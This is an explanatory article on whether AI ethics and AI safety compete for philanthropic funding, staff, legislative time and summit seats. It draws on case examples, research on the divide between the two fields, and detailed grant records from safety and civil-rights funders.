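# AI ethics and AI safety: competition for philanthropic money and access to policymakers

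## What are AI ethics and AI safety, and what might they compete for?

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and advocacy about the damage artificial intelligence can do. People in AI ethics work on harms that AI systems cause now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the loss of workers' rights. People in AI safety try to prevent catastrophe from more advanced systems through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Both press governments to regulate AI, and since 2023 each has been accused of taking money, staff posts, legislators' time or summit seats that the other needed.

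Both fields took shape in the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026). AI safety grew out of writing by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the risk that very capable machines might end human civilisation. AI ethics came from an older tradition of studying what algorithms do to society, and it grew faster once systems in everyday use began to cause documented harm. The quarrel between the fields became much more visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts how other researchers working on AI's risks to society attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers while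 ignoring harms the industry was already causing.

### A wrongful arrest and a possible weapon

The arrest of Angela Lipps is a typical concern of AI ethics. In July 2025 police arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, outside her Tennessee home for bank thefts around Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (ABC News, 2026) describes her legal complaint. The thief had used a fake ID, and an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo used face-recognition software that matched its picture to a photograph of Lipps on social media. She alleges that a Fargo detective then requested a warrant without investigating properly. She spent about six months in custody, part of it while Tennessee dealt with unrelated probation matters, and was released after bank records indicated that she was in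 Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Most of this account is her side of a lawsuit, but Fargo's police chief at the time has admitted to errors in the investigation, as Ratanpal (2026) reported in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*.

Her case is one of a series. CBS News (2026), in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, counted over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let another wrongful-arrest suit proceed, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

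A typical AI safety concern is that a model could help someone make a weapon. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used its Claude models for biology that could also serve weapons development, and it banned accounts and tightened its safeguards, as Fox Business reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The company could not tell whether the work was legitimate, because the research behind a vaccine can also help someone engineer a pathogen, as Volz describes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

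Researchers have run experiments to find out how much such models help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet on biology problems solved at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of laboratory tasks that model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. Models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether novices completed the core set of tasks. That result may already be out of date, because *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak et al., 2026) found from the participants' transcripts that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate.

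The two examples rest on different kinds of evidence, which explains a good deal of the mistrust between the camps. Lipps is a named person with a jail record and a lawsuit. Nobody in the biology cases is known to have built a weapon, so the argument for acting has to rest on experiments, blocked accounts and a judgement about where the technology is heading. People who want proof of injury before spending money will tend to favour work on cases like Lipps's, while those who think that proof would come too late will favour work on the biological risks.

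### Why the labels fit badly

Many problems belong to both camps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the report that contains the biology cases, covers seven areas of misuse. Another of these is surveillance, a long-standing subject of AI ethics, and the examples include systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. The same team covers both surveillance and biological weapons.

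The names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" do not clearly separate the two fields. Bristow and colleagues point out that discrimination is a matter of safety for someone whom a biased police system singles out. A duty to protect future generations is also an ethical position. The labels "near-term" and "long-term", which people often use instead, are no clearer, because bias will be around for the foreseeable future and a failure to control AI could do serious damage within a decade. There are also more than two positions, since people who agree about catastrophic risk disagree about open-source models, the power of AI companies and whether anyone can slow the technology down. When Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers across both fields, they judged "safety" and "ethics" too coarse and grouped the researchers by primary research area instead. Of these, 32 worked in technical research, 26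 in sociotechnical research (studying AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 in governance and 10 in normative research.

Bristow and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between the two fields to different estimates of how likely people are to build autonomous systems they cannot control. AI safety researchers generally expect this to happen if the technology keeps developing, while AI ethics researchers tend to think the chance is negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. The fields also differ in their values, with much work in AI safety aiming to protect the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, and much work in AI ethics giving priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. They disagree less about policy than their rhetoric suggests, since both want binding rules for AI companies and have backed many of the same proposals.

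### How separate is the research?

Two studies have measured the gap between the fields in the academic literature. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between ethics and safety. The ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences, and the safety papers came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. It scored 95.4% of the papers low on both measures, a category the study calls "disengaged". Of the remaining 163, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side without engaging with the other field's positions, 59 tried to bridge the fields, and 32 attacked the other field's framing. These attacks made up 1.48% of the ethics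 papers and 0.34% of the safety papers.

It is easy to read too much into the 95.4%, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring cannot detect refusal. A paper on making image classifiers robust to noise, for example, counts as disengaged simply because its subject doesn't call for a discussion of fairness. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When the two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was modest at first, and it rose to a respectable level only after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores. The finding that most papers in each field don't engage with the other still seems sound, since 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. Their subjects also differ, with face recognition appearing almost only in the ethics papers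 and catastrophic risk almost only in the safety papers, although both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then built a co-authorship network of researchers with at least two of these papers. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field, more than would be expected by chance. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels were shuffled at random.

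They also claim that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people, but the evidence for this is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but the figure is already 52.9% in the network with shuffled labels. Most of the concentration therefore reflects how these researchers publish in general rather than the divide between the fields. The claim also fits poorly with another of their findings, that 51% of authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields. One stray term is enough to count, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that individual researchers cross between the fields more readily than teams do.

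Neither study shows whether the fields compete. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including funding, but do not analyze funding. Two groups that never co-author papers can still apply to the same foundation or seek the same senator's time.

### The distraction argument

The charge that AI safety takes from AI ethics usually goes by the name of the distraction argument. In the version that Roytburg and Miller summarise, attention to unlikely but enormous dangers diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that fall mostly on marginalised communities, and justice for those communities is put off until someone has dealt with the speculative risk. The argument is at its strongest as a claim about resources:

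1. The money, staff, official time and seats available for AI policy are finite.
2. Work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms draw on the same ones.
3. When work on catastrophic risks takes more, growth in the total does not make up the difference for present harms.

Present harms therefore get less than they otherwise would. This version of the argument could be true even if every AI safety advocate sincerely wished AI ethics well, and even if catastrophic risks were as serious as those advocates believe.

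That is an advantage over the more familiar version, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In that version, talk of existential risk does harm through industry, by feeding hype and investment, raising the standing of technology executives and letting companies steer public debate towards the future. For each step, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the effect is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from current harms. They find weak points throughout. For instance, companies' recent public statements show plenty of concern about immediate harms, because those are the ones that damage a brand.

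The resource version of the argument avoids the question of corporate motives, but it still has to show that one agenda's gains cause the other's losses. Few people dispute that resources are finite, but budgets can grow. Whether the two agendas draw on the same pool is an empirical question whose answer varies by resource. A donor who funds AI safety might otherwise have paid for malaria nets, in which case AI ethics lost nothing. The argument depends mostly on whether the total can grow. Bristow and colleagues list the degree to which resources are zero-sum among the camps' disagreements, and some in AI safety deny that there is an imbalance at all. Experiments on individual readers cannot settle the matter. One found that stories about existential risk did not reduce concern about current harms, but, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it did not show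 whether such stories affect funding or regulators' attention.

The argument is also separate from the question of which problem matters more. Some people in AI safety compare working only on algorithmic harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. That is a claim about priorities, and whether it is right doesn't show whether either side has taken anything from the other. Displacement could happen in both directions.

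### Money, staff, agenda space and seats

Economists call a good "rival" when one person's use of it prevents another's. Grant money is rival because it can't be spent twice, but whether a grant to one field reduces the other's funding depends on what the donor would otherwise have done with the money. If a foundation has a fixed budget for AI and both fields apply, a gain for one is a loss for the other. If the fields have different donors, or a donor funds AI work only because of catastrophic risk, a grant to one field may take nothing from the other.

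The two fields can also compete for staff, at least in the short run, because people can hold only one full-time job. The research networks suggest that the overlap in candidates is limited. A specialist in discrimination law, for example, is not an obvious hire for a team that tests models for dangerous biology. Competition is more likely over generalists, recent graduates and scarce posts. A congressional office with room for one outside AI adviser will choose someone from one field or the other. Training can increase the supply of advisers over several years, but the number of posts is harder to increase.

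Agenda space, the limited time and staff effort that a legislature or summit can give to issues, is harder to expand. A committee that spends the spring on a bill about catastrophic risk has less time for one about hiring algorithms. It can ease this conflict by adding sessions when interest in AI rises, or by working on measures that serve both camps, such as a rule requiring independent audits, a subject both fields have published on.

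Of the four, the two fields compete most clearly for seats at meetings, because space is limited and organisers choose whom to invite. But organisers can book a larger room or add a second event, and one guest may speak for both sets of concerns. A seat also gives less influence than it seems to if the host has already written the closing statement.

### A test for displacement

Suppose a legislature's committees spend 100 hours a year on AI, 80% of them on present harms. Interest in catastrophic risks then surges, and some years later the committees spend 250 hours a year on AI, 40% of them on present harms.

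| | Total hours on AI | Share for present harms | Hours for present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| After | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| Without the surge (assumed) | 160 | 80% | 128 |

An AI safety advocate can truthfully say that present harms gained 20 hours, and an AI ethics advocate can truthfully reply that their share halved. Neither fact shows whether the surge took time away from present harms, because that depends on what would have happened without it. If AI had become a bigger subject anyway, and the total had reached 160 hours with the share unchanged, present harms would have received 128 hours. They received 100, so in that case the surge displaced 28 hours.

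The conclusion reverses if the total would have stayed at 100 hours without the surge. Present harms would then have received 80 hours, 20 fewer than they did. The break-even point is a total of 125 hours, because 80% of that is the 100 hours they received. The surge displaced present harms only if the total would otherwise have been higher than 125 hours, and they gained from it if the total would have been lower.

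Absolute amount, share and counterfactual are therefore three separate questions, and their answers can differ. In the example, both agendas grew, with catastrophic risks going from 20 hours to 150, but present harms still got fewer hours than they would have otherwise. Records such as grant databases, hearing transcripts or guest lists are enough to answer the first two questions. The counterfactual has to be inferred from indirect evidence, such as what a donor funded before taking up AI, whether a bill on present harms stalled in the same weeks that a bill on catastrophic risk moved, or how a comparable legislature behaved where AI safety had little presence.

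## Who pays for policy work on AI safety?

The largest donors to AI safety, and to the policy work within it, are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and still spends large sums on global health and farm animal welfare. The couple were already giving on a large scale when they began funding AI safety, about fifteen years after the field's first organisation opened.

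### From private donors to Open Philanthropy

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the field's money to a handful of private donors. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, which at first aimed to speed up the arrival of machines more capable than people. It turned to the dangers of such machines in 2005 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The investor Peter Thiel was its lead donor. The institute and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford worked mainly on the technical question of how to make a very capable machine act on human values.

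In the 2010s effective altruism became the strongest influence on the field. The movement uses evidence and calculation to decide where money and careers do the most good. Bigger donors arrived at about the same time. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and the next year Open Philanthropy began a programme on AI risk that had made $330 million in grants by 2023.

Campos and Schiff write that the AI safety field turned to policy in the months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when politicians suddenly wanted advice and funders spent more on governance. That is true of the field as a whole, but Open Philanthropy started earlier. By the end of 2021, it had given one Washington think tank over $100 million.

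### How Open Philanthropy chose what to fund

Open Philanthropy compared causes on importance, neglectedness and tractability. A problem is important if it affects many individuals or affects them badly, neglected if few others spend money on it, and tractable if more money would make a difference. Malaria is important and tractable, but it isn't neglected, because governments and other foundations already spend billions on it. Catastrophe from AI could affect everyone alive, and in 2015 hardly anyone was paying to prevent it. It scored worst on tractability because nobody knew what would help. Open Philanthropy accepted this because it practised "hits-based giving", in which most grants may fail so long as a few succeed on a very large scale.

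Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote in late 2020, gives an example of a hit in technology policy from the end of the Cold War. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the nuclear weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union, so expertise was ready when Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar needed it. The task force's researchers took their findings to the senators in 1991, at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged, and one of them then helped to draft the senators' bill. The resulting programme had got rid of more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

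Muehlhauser was much less sure which AI laws to want. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might push development towards countries with lower safety standards. He worked through what such doubt does to the value of a grant:

- A $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units.
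- Another has the same 40% chance of success and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 40 − 20 = 20 units, half as much for the same money.

A funder that thinks this way can tolerate a lot of failure but very little risk of backfiring. Campaigning for a particular law looked like a poor bet, so Open Philanthropy mostly paid for research, training and advice, which would be useful whichever laws turned out to be right. Neglectedness also favoured this kind of spending, because a neglected field has few organisations to fund, and a donor with hundreds of millions of dollars has to enlarge them or start new ones.

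### The think-tank grants

The clearest case is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which Open Philanthropy paid to launch in January 2019 with $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* justifies the grant on the grounds that officials would soon face calls to act on AI, and that many in national security equated technological superiority with safety, although a race for superiority could make accidents more likely. Open Philanthropy also feared that CSET might draw attention to AI and so bring on regulation too early.

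Much of the case for the grant rested on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny went to the White House in early 2021, but Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million that August, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. He later became president of RAND, a research organisation that works largely for the US government, and Open Philanthropy made a series of gifts to RAND for him to spend at his discretion. The first, in April 2023, went to a training programme in technology policy and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*.

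Open Philanthropy's grantees include the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington. In 2017 and 2018 Open Philanthropy paid Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, to write *Technology Roulette*, a report on losing control of advanced technology, and to brief officials on it. Larger grants for AI governance followed. A younger think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, received $11.5 million in 2025, according to a copy of the database record in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*.

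| Recipient | Date | Amount | Term | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | 5 years | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | 3 years | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5,149,398 | 3 years | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | | Good Ventures |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
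| RAND | April 2024 | $2,500,000 | | Good Ventures |
| RAND | August 2024 | $6,000,000 | | Good Ventures |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2,500,000 | | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | After the 2022 grant | $8,324,325 | 3 years | Good Ventures |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2025 | $11,510,081 | 2 years | Longterm Wiki |

Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) come to $101.9 million. Other foundations gave it far less. The Hewlett Foundation gave $2 million in 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity and another $3 million in 2022, about a twentieth of Open Philanthropy's total.

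A good deal of what counts as "AI safety" money has paid for conventional research on national security rather than work on catastrophic risks. CSET initially focused on AI and security in general, and some of Matheny's 2025 gift went to a new centre at RAND to study China. Muehlhauser wrote that he would fund a project that might help with the most powerful future systems even if the people doing it had no interest in those systems.

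### How much goes to policy?

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has risen quickly. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. It says it is moving quickly mainly because its staff think that AI with very large effects on the world may arrive within a few years, and because they want organisations to grow now so that they can make good use of other donors' money later.

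These figures cover technical safety research, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations), with no separate amount for policy. Three of the biggest recent grants, totalling nearly $300 million, went to work other than policy. Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligning AI with human intentions, received $160 million; Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, received over $70 million; and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, received $68 million.

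The latest grants to two think tanks, CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, come to about $8.5 million a year when spread over their terms, and the 2025 gift to RAND brings the total to $11 million. The real amount spent on policy must be a good deal higher, because Coefficient Giving has also supported the Horizon fellowship, which places specialists in government offices, and it invites proposals from smaller groups. One call, listed in *Request for Proposals* with a January 2026 deadline, offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for work on subjects including policy, law and international coordination.

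Policy spending is also likely to grow. In 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney to build a new team for US AI policy, while Muehlhauser's team, which used to run that portfolio, now concentrates on governance and international policy. Coefficient Giving expects the new grantmakers to allocate "tens of millions of dollars per year" and sometimes substantially more, according to its recruitment notice, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. If each of five people allocated $20 million, US policy would get $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to its other AI work in 2026. Policy has probably been getting tens of millions of dollars a year. Election spending, which *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi 2026) covers, is additional.

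Even the funder has found it hard to separate spending on policy from other spending. In 2020 Muehlhauser listed 37 grants whose aims included AI governance. He thought almost all the money from 22 of these grants had gone to governance, while for another 11, less than 35% of the money had. He called these percentages guesses, because a research institute with a general grant can move money between technical and policy projects.

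### Other safety funders

Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises wealthy people on where to give. It directed over $60 million in 2025 and seems to have directed well over $150 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, gave roughly $30 million to AI safety in 2025 and planned about $100 million for 2026. Its interests include AI misuse and cooperation between advanced AI systems.

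Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million in 2025. He is more willing than Open Philanthropy has been to back specific restrictions, including liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. The fund also supports some of the same institutions as Open Philanthropy, including RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which received about $1 million from it in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. Longterm Wiki also lists $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell, whose subject is much closer to AI ethics.

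In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed nearly three times as much to AI safety as Longview, Macroscopic and Tallinn's fund combined. The comparison is rough, because the funders define AI safety differently and the same dollar can pass through more than one of them.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, is harder to classify because it both campaigns and makes grants. Its money comes largely from one gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it digital coins then worth about $665 million. The gift provided a source of income independent of Moskovitz and Tuna.

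Some of the sector's money goes to journalism. Open Philanthropy gave $1.1 million to support *Asterisk*, a quarterly that covers topics related to effective altruism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit close to the AI safety movement, has pledged $10 million by the end of 2027 for newsrooms and independent reporters (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Tarbell also pays reporters' salaries at other newsrooms. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, lists Bloomberg, NBC News and the Guardian among these newsrooms and argues that the money buys alarming coverage. Establishing that would require more than a list of newsrooms, such as a comparison of what Tarbell-funded reporters and their colleagues write on the same subject.

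### Why the totals disagree

This funding came under political attack in November 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, claimed that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of the technology. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps organisations that warn of catastrophe from AI. She had counted more than $1 billion from a small group of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

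Weiss-Blatt's figures vary widely depending on what she includes. Two of her earlier summaries came to $500 million and $883 million. In a post that *Test Information Space* reproduces, she explained that neither included the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, which came from a single gift of cryptocurrency. With it, she wrote, they came to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Her October 2026 map totals $2.879 billion.

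A total like this is good evidence that the network is large and that a few people pay for much of it, which Coefficient Giving itself acknowledges. It is weak evidence of influence on government, because it combines money for studying the risk with money for campaigning about it. To estimate what policy groups can spend in a year, someone would have to exclude the technical research, divide multi-year grants by their length, and avoid counting money twice when an organisation receives it as a gift and then grants it to others. Even an accurate total would not show that people would trust AI if the money had gone elsewhere.

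A larger estimate comes from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, whose report counts $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion pledged, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's grants to all its causes, including malaria and farm animals, totaled about $2.8 billion up to 2024, and only some 12% went to AI safety, according to an analysis that Longterm Wiki cites. The Bull Moose figure almost certainly includes a lot besides work on AI. For example, it counts hundreds of millions of dollars in political donations.

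Even careful estimates of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety conflict. The analysis behind the 12% puts it at $336 million up to 2024, while Campos and Schiff put it at $330 million by 2023. If both were right and counted the same things, 2024 would have added only $6 million, yet the funder says it committed $168 million that year. The most likely explanation is that they define the category differently. For instance, a $23 million grant for the Centre for Effective Altruism helps recruit people into AI safety and other causes, so one analyst may include it and another may leave it out.

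The records disagree about the size of some grants. An earlier version of Open Philanthropy's page listed the 2022 grant to CNAS as $4,816,710, and the page now lists it as $5,149,398. CSET reports its last large grant as $42 million, about $3 million more than the database does. The gap is wider for RAND. The database pages in the table add up to $24.5 million for 2023 and 2024, while Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which summarises US tax filings, shows $39.3 million from Good Ventures over the same two years. Part of the difference may be money for other subjects, but the filings describe most of these payments only as general support, so they don't show how much was for AI.

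### Dependence on one donor

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving conceded that it and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and that other donors could correct its blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to see that technical safety research was becoming more productive, and that a smaller fund had been supporting that work in the meantime.

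It also explained that Good Ventures declines some grants that its advisers think are outstanding. For example, some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy may not suit the foundation. This was a serious gap in 2025, when Republicans controlled the White House and Congress and AI safety advocates wanted federal rules. Coefficient Giving tries to fill the gap by taking such proposals to other donors. It advises more than twenty people who give large amounts to AI safety.

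For policy groups, unlike a charity that hands out bed nets, the source of the money can matter as much as the amount. A right-of-centre think tank is more persuasive to its audience with visibly right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European law does better with European ones. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees also want only a minority of their budget to come from any one source, which can leave money unspent. A group that limits Good Ventures to half its budget and raises $2 million elsewhere can accept only $2 million from Good Ventures, even if the foundation would give more. Each further dollar from another donor lets the group accept one more from Good Ventures.

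Campos and Schiff see two further dangers. A movement that relies on a few rich donors suffers when those donors get into trouble, as grantees found out in 2022 when Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in scandal. The sector's close ties to AI companies may also make it reluctant to fund work those companies would consider hostile. Campos and Schiff use a dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 to show how hard it is to tell what difference a grant has made. Critics within the movement say the grant helped speed up the technology they feared. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some say over OpenAI's approach to safety.

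Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates the safety practices of AI companies, as *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out. SaferAI has still downgraded companies, so this funding hasn't simply produced friendly ratings. Campos founded SaferAI, so his warning about narrow funding and ties to industry applies to his own organisation.

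The donor base appears to be widening. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That was more than double the previous year's amount and about a fifth of its giving across all causes. The organization's new name was meant to reflect the change, and its staff expect far more money from other donors. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an appeal for recruits, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. Good Ventures is speeding up its spending to prepare for them, though *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* calls the future money "far from guaranteed".

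*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that much of the funding for AI safety policy work depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. If the listings succeed, policy groups will rely less on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but more of their budgets will come from people who made their fortunes at the companies those groups want governments to regulate.

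## Who pays for policy work on AI ethics and civil rights?

Money for AI ethics comes from established American foundations, chiefly Ford, MacArthur, Open Society, Omidyar, Mozilla, Kapor and Rockefeller. The field has no donor comparable to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Most of the foundations worked on civil rights or internet policy before they took up AI. They often fund the same organisations, and even a favoured group may get only a few hundred thousand dollars a year from each.

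### From civil rights and the internet to AI

Ford has supported American civil-rights groups since the 1960s, and in its database it still lists most of its AI ethics grants under "Civil and Human Rights" as well as "Technology". Open Society, which George Soros founded, came to AI ethics through its work on free expression and surveillance, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, through its work on the open internet. In 2015 these three joined MacArthur and the Knight Foundation in the NetGain Partnership, which coordinates grants on technology and society. Smaller funders such as Democracy Fund later helped pay for the partnership. Given their backgrounds, the foundations saw AI as a matter of discrimination and accountability.

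The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ran an early joint project, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative of 2017. It received $26 million up to 2022, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). The money came from Luminate (part of Pierre Omidyar's group of philanthropies), the Knight and Hewlett foundations, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Hoffman is optimistic about AI and expects it to give everyone a medical assistant and a tutor.

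Later grants went increasingly to independent groups. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. The Chronicle of Philanthropy credits their research with persuading Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back from face recognition in 2020. Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which combines research with art and campaigning. Gebru left Google after a dispute over a research paper and in 2021 launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), to work "free from Big Tech's pervasive influence". MacArthur, Ford, Kapor, Open Society and Rockefeller gave DAIR its first $3.7 million. Groups that want this independence can hardly take money from AI companies, so they depend heavily on foundations.

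According to the same article, technology billionaires tend to fund work on AI's benefits, while foundations with older fortunes tend to fund research on its harms. Omidyar, who founded eBay, is an exception. His Omidyar Network has supported antitrust lawsuits against Google and helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company (*How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025).

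### Many funders and small grants

Data & Society, a research institute in New York, shows how this network differs from the one around Open Philanthropy. It lists nine funders for 2022, including Ford, MacArthur, Open Society, Omidyar Network, Hewlett and one anonymous donor, and none of the terms listed runs beyond 2024. CSET, by contrast, got over $100 million from one donor. An institute with nine funders can survive losing one, but its staff have to write more applications and reports, and short grants keep them from planning far ahead.

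The pattern has exceptions. In 2023 the Knight Foundation announced $30 million for a new institute on ethical technology at Georgetown, which also houses CSET.

Many of the grants are flexible. The MacArthur Foundation gives general operating support "whenever possible", according to its *Technology in the Public Interest*. This matters for policy work because US tax law forbids private foundations to earmark grants for lobbying, but a charity can spend part of a general grant on it, within limits. The charity can also reassign staff quickly when a bill appears.

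Some grantees can also sue. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has a large paying membership, represented Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match. The 2024 settlement bars the city's police from arresting anyone based solely on such a match. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) files lawsuits and complaints to regulators. In 2019, it asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue, whose software assessed job applicants from video interviews.

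A lawsuit can change what a police force does without taking up a legislature's time, so AI ethics has a way to influence policy that doesn't require competing with AI safety for lawmakers' attention. Groups such as the ACLU also raise money from their members, so foundation grants understate what AI ethics can spend. Counting the ACLU's whole budget would be just as misleading, since most of its work has nothing to do with AI.

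Foundations sometimes fund civil rights groups specifically for AI work. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave the ACLU's charitable arm $500,000 in 2025 to analyse AI policy and test for discrimination online. McGovern is better known for promoting AI, and in 2021 it committed $40 million to help non-profits use AI and data.

### What three groups received

The foundations' databases record grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and AI for the People, which works against disinformation aimed at Black communities. The grants range from tens of thousands of dollars to just over a million. At the low end, the MacArthur Foundation's *YarnLabs* lists $45,000 for a white paper on image datasets and $25,000 to help the League's team attend the Sundance film festival, where a documentary about its work was premiering. At the high end, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million for three years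 of the League's core costs. The Heising-Simons Foundation gave the League $400,000 in flexible support.

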